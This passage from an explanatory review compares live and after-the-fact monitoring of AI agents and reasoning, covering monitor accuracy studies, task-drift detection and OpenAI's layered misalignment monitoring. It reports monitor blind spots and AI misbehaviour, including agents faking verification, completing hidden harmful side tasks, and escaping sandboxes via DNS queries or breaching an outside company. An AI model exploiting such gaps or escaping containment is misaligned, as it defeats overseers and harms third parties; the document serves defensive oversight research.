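Neither approach can recover information that never enters the record, such as the real cause of an answer when the written reasoning is unfaithful.

### Physics solutions, whole and step by step

Yeadon and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 237 physics solutions. Eight language models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, looked for the first false step in each solution. In one condition, they read the whole solution. In another, they received it one step at a time, and an alarm at any step counted as an alarm for the solution. In a third, they received the whole solution and the correct final answer.

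The table gives averages over the eight monitors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the specificity (the share of sound solutions that raise no alarm), so guessing scores 0.5.

| | One step at a time | Whole solution | Whole solution and correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Faulty solutions missed | 42.2% | 38.3% | 16.5% |
| First false step named exactly | 19.6% | 26.1% | 37.9% |

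Judging step by step was worse than judging whole solutions on every measure. The difference in balanced accuracy is small, and the stepwise score falls within the 95% interval for whole solutions (0.605 to 0.666). Stepwise judging was further behind at naming the exact step.

The stepwise monitors did worse mainly because they missed more errors. Their average miss rate of 42.2% and balanced accuracy of 0.614 imply an average specificity of about 0.65, almost the same as the 0.655 for whole solutions. This suggests that repeated checks did not cause many more false alarms.

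Specificity in the stepwise condition ranged from 0.178 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.967 for Fable 5. The same two monitors scored 0.078 and 0.961 on whole solutions, so the wide range reflects differences between the models, not the stepwise procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would be useless for stopping generation automatically in either condition, since it flagged about 82% of sound solutions when it read them step by step and 92% when it read them whole.

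Yeadon and colleagues warn that the stepwise condition changes several things at once, because it hides the later steps, splits up the text, requires a decision at every step and doesn't match the other conditions in cost. They treat the result as evidence that online monitoring can be substantially harder than tests on whole solutions suggest, but they don't claim to measure how much harder.

The instructions may also have contributed, because they told the monitor to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps and to judge only the newest one. A monitor that detected an error in step 3 only when it reached step 6 had no proper way to report it. An online monitor that could revise its judgements of earlier steps might catch some of the missed errors, although late.

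### How much the answer helps

Having the correct answer improved balanced accuracy far more than seeing the whole solution did. About a third of that improvement came from fewer false alarms, as average specificity rose from 0.655 to 0.757. The rest came from catching more of the solutions with a wrong final answer, where detection rose by 29.9 percentage points. There is no sign that the answer helped with the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, where detection fell by 8.3 points (interval −19.6 to +3.0).

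A program that ignored the physics and compared only the final answer with the correct one would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this dataset, which is higher than the monitors' average. Much of what looks like better review of the reasoning is therefore just checking the result. This is fine if the aim is to keep wrong answers from users, but it won't catch an agent that gets the right result by doing something it shouldn't.

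Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors false answers labelled as correct. When the false answer matched the solution's own wrong answer, the share of faulty solutions that the monitors flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error without being given an answer. The monitors later passed the solution in 2 of these cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one. Stronger monitors were misled too, with Fable 5 flagging 83% of the faulty solutions without an answer and 19% with a false one.

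The reverse test paired 50 sound solutions with wrong answers labelled as correct, and the flag rate rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the new alarms, the monitor located the error in a step of the working rather than in the conclusion, so it had reported a nonexistent error to explain the mismatch.

Reference answers can be wrong even when no experimenter has falsified them. Of 99 questions that the researchers examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. A reviewer who relies on the outcome needs to know that the reference answer is correct. The same results also matter for benchmarks of online monitors, because a test that supplies the correct answer will overstate how well a monitor works during a run, before any answer exists.

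### Agent runs cut off at the first risky action

The gap was larger for agents. In HINTBench, Wang and colleagues asked models to judge complete runs as safe or unsafe. They then cut off each unsafe run just after its first risky action, took random prefixes of safe runs, and asked again. The best score fell from 80.34 out of 100 on complete runs to 64.43 on partial runs.

Those two scores come from different models. Each score also averages the F1 for unsafe runs and the F1 for safe runs, so it depends on the proportion of runs that are unsafe. About three quarters of the complete runs were unsafe, compared with half of the prefixes. Detection and false alarm rates don't depend on that proportion, and the published scores are detailed enough to calculate them.

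| Model | What it read | Score | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Complete run | 80.34 | 88% | 24% |
| | Prefix | 64.35 | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Complete run | 72.37 | 86% | 40% |
| | Prefix | 64.43 | 45% | 13% |

Both models raised fewer alarms of every kind when they had less to read. A designer could offset some of this drop by making the monitor more sensitive. But balanced accuracy also fell, from about 82% to 67% for Claude and from 73% to 66% for GPT-5.5, so a higher threshold for raising alarms probably isn't the whole explanation.

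The complete runs also contained more risky steps to find, since risky runs in HINTBench have 2.3 on average and each prefix ends at the first. The 40% is therefore roughly Claude's chance of catching the first risky action. A live monitor would get more chances as the run continued, so it would eventually flag more than 40% of the unsafe runs. Those later chances help little, however, if the first risky action is a payment to the wrong account.

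Each model judged each prefix once, so the test did not measure how false alarms can build up during live monitoring. Wang and colleagues call the test an offline proxy because nobody intervened in a running agent.

### When tracking the prefix did better

In one comparison, a monitor that saw only prefixes of each run far outperformed a judge that read the whole record. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studied agents that drift away from the task the user authorised while each step still looks reasonable. An agent might, for example, start reading files unrelated to the request. The test included 80 sound runs and 81 that drift after a marked step, with tasks that involved operating a desktop computer, analysing company filings and querying clinical records.

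Their monitor, RGE, tracks whether the agent is keeping to its role, its goal and the available evidence. Before the run, a language model lists what the task requires and what would show that each requirement is complete. After each step, a model fills in a fixed set of fields about that step, such as whether the action fits the agent's role. Fixed formulas convert the fields into a deviation score $u_t$ and a running total,

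$$s_t = \gamma s_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much of the old total carries over. The monitor raises an alarm if either number crosses its threshold, and some serious combinations of signals also trigger one.

In one run, the agent finished setting a computer's volume at step 4 but kept checking it. Steps 5 and 6 had deviation scores of 0.47 and 0.38. The total reached 0.78 at step 6, above the limit of 0.65, so the monitor raised an alarm.

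He and colleagues compared RGE with two existing safety judges, R-Judge and AgentAuditor. They averaged the results over three underlying models and the three kinds of task.

| Monitor | What it reads | F1 on drift | Sound runs with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | The current step | 28.6 | 99.1% |
| R-Judge | The last three steps | 32.3 | 99.6% |
| AgentAuditor | The complete record | 29.5 | 99.6% |
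| RGE | The prefix, with a memory of the task | 86.2 | 99.1% |

This doesn't show that prefixes are better evidence than complete records, because the judges had to decide whether a run was safe, while RGE checked whether it still matched the task. The test defined a fault as a departure from the task, and a run can drift from its task without being unsafe in the ordinary sense. The researchers also designed the drifting runs around the same three categories that RGE tracks. They describe the gaps as contrasts between designs, not as the effect of any one component.

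Structure also helps reviewers. In a separate experiment, the researchers had models score complete runs for role, goal and evidence, and the scores separated drifting runs from sound ones with an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99. A structured reviewer might therefore match or beat RGE, but the main comparison didn't include one. The table does suggest that reading more of the run won't help much if the judge is looking for the wrong thing.

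Some faults are hard to see both during a run and afterwards. RGE was also tested on agents that do needless extra work or only appear to verify their results. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, it caught 30 of 31 such runs on desktop tasks but 2 of 56 on the other tasks. A desktop usually shows when a task is complete, whereas extra reading of company filings looks like careful analysis. It looks the same in the complete record, so waiting until the end wouldn't obviously help.

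In most cases, RGE's alarms came at the start of the drift or about a step later. Since RGE reads each action together with its result, even an immediate alarm comes after the first drifting action has run. To prevent that action, a designer would have to apply the same checks to proposed actions, with less evidence because there would be no results yet.

### Finding the responsible step afterwards

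Models that can tell from a complete record that a run went wrong often can't identify the step where it did. Dubey cites a failure-attribution study in which review after the run identified the responsible step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models are still weak on HINTBench, which tests a different task, and no model reached 38 out of 100 when it had to identify both the risky step and the exact type of fault.

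Trained people scored 73 on the same task, so the records contain much of the information that the models miss. HINTBench may somewhat overstate human performance, because it kept only runs that three annotators had all accepted. Even expert annotators often disagreed about the first error in the physics solutions.

Knowing the outcome can also lead a monitor to look for the error in the wrong place. When Yeadon and colleagues gave their monitors the correct answer, the monitors named the exact step more often, but they also placed the error too late in 34.7% of faulty solutions, up from 20.9%. They may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped at the first problem they found.

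If a live alarm is correct, the fault must lie in the part of the run generated up to that point. A reviewer can search that part and use the rest of the run as supporting evidence. For an operator who wants to roll the run back, even a rough limit on where the fault lies may be more useful than a confident choice of the wrong step.

### What each can do that the other cannot

Only a live monitor can stop the bakery's agent from ordering the wrong number of bags, or save the computation that a run would have used before failing. But once a run is stopped, nobody learns how it would have ended, so an operator who halts every flagged run can't tell from the results how many alarms were false. One solution is to let some flagged runs continue where mistakes are harmless, and check whether the alarms were right.

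Later review also makes appeals possible. A user whose request was wrongly blocked can ask a person to look at the complete record and reverse the decision. The run may be lost, but the operator can add the case to the calibration data.

A reviewer can apply rules that didn't exist during the run. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each stored run into a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did and what happened. This model received no information about which rules would matter later. A second model then checked the ledger against each new rule without reading the original run.

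In a set of runs where half the agents had secretly completed a harmful side task, checking eight rules with a ledger took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per run, including the tokens used to write the ledger. Rereading the run for each rule took 240,000 tokens. For rules that depend on several facts, a 12-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.777 with the ledger and 0.706 with the full run. A 31-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.713 with the full run.

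Most of that improvement came from one rule, which forbade emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned. The larger model with the full run did better on rules that forbid a single action, and ledgers sometimes lost evidence from message texts and long tool outputs. An operator should therefore keep the original records too. Nagarajan and colleagues tested only stored runs, but a model can also write a ledger during a run, so an online monitor might benefit from one too.

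Some evidence, such as a user's reaction to a reply, exists only after the run, so a monitor can't use it while the model is generating that reply. OpenAI describes using reasoning models to examine real conversations for signs in users' reactions that something went wrong, including problems the users hadn't noticed.

Reviewers can also look for patterns across many runs. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks monitor flags throughout reinforcement learning to spot emerging behaviours and to help decide whether to continue or change the training. A steady rise in flags of the same kind is less likely to be a false alarm than a single flag.

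### How OpenAI combines them

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the company's system for monitoring its own models, which has four automated layers and a human response. Most of the details here come from two news reports on it, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (in Spanish).

| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
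|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activations | Sends suspicious activity to layer 1, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: reviewing model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulated evaluations |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's available history | Reconstructs events and can run code in isolation |
| 3: automated investigation | The record together with network logs and other data, for sensitive work | Decides whether to alert a person |

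As in Anthropic's cascade, the later layers use more computation on fewer cases, which gives the system some of the advantages of later review while the agent is still running. The reviewing model has the same context the agent had when it acted, but the investigating agent can read further back and test whether a suspected problem is real.

The random 5% sample can catch misbehaviour that the probes miss. If a new kind of misbehaviour appeared in 20 separate cases and the probes flagged none of them, the sample would have about a 64% chance of including at least one. A single case would have only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, so the sample is better for discovering kinds of misbehaviour that the probes repeatedly miss than for stopping rare incidents.

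Some of the monitoring described as "live" happens only at intervals. OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, directly to the reviewing model without screening them with probes first. According to NDTV Profit, this model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Such a check can interrupt a long run, but it cannot prevent actions the agent has already taken during the turn.

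OpenAI therefore relies on other barriers to prevent the first harmful action. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company should train frontier models without live internet access, and describes sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers to contain them. OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, and more on the model's alignment and system-level controls after release.

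Some work serves both purposes. One set of investigating agents looks for security incidents that may need intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox, while another looks for behaviour worth studying. OpenAI also audits internal traffic and replays recorded incidents to test its monitors, using later review to improve live monitoring.

In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running monitors for misaligned behaviour on those evaluations. When it replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the recording.

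That would have left plenty of time to intervene. But as Diario TI notes, OpenAI ran the replay itself and nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also expanded the system in response to this incident, so the replay is a weak test of whether the system would catch something new.

A real case in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, the requests that computers send to look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, too late to prevent the escape, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened the containment, which protected later runs as well as this one.
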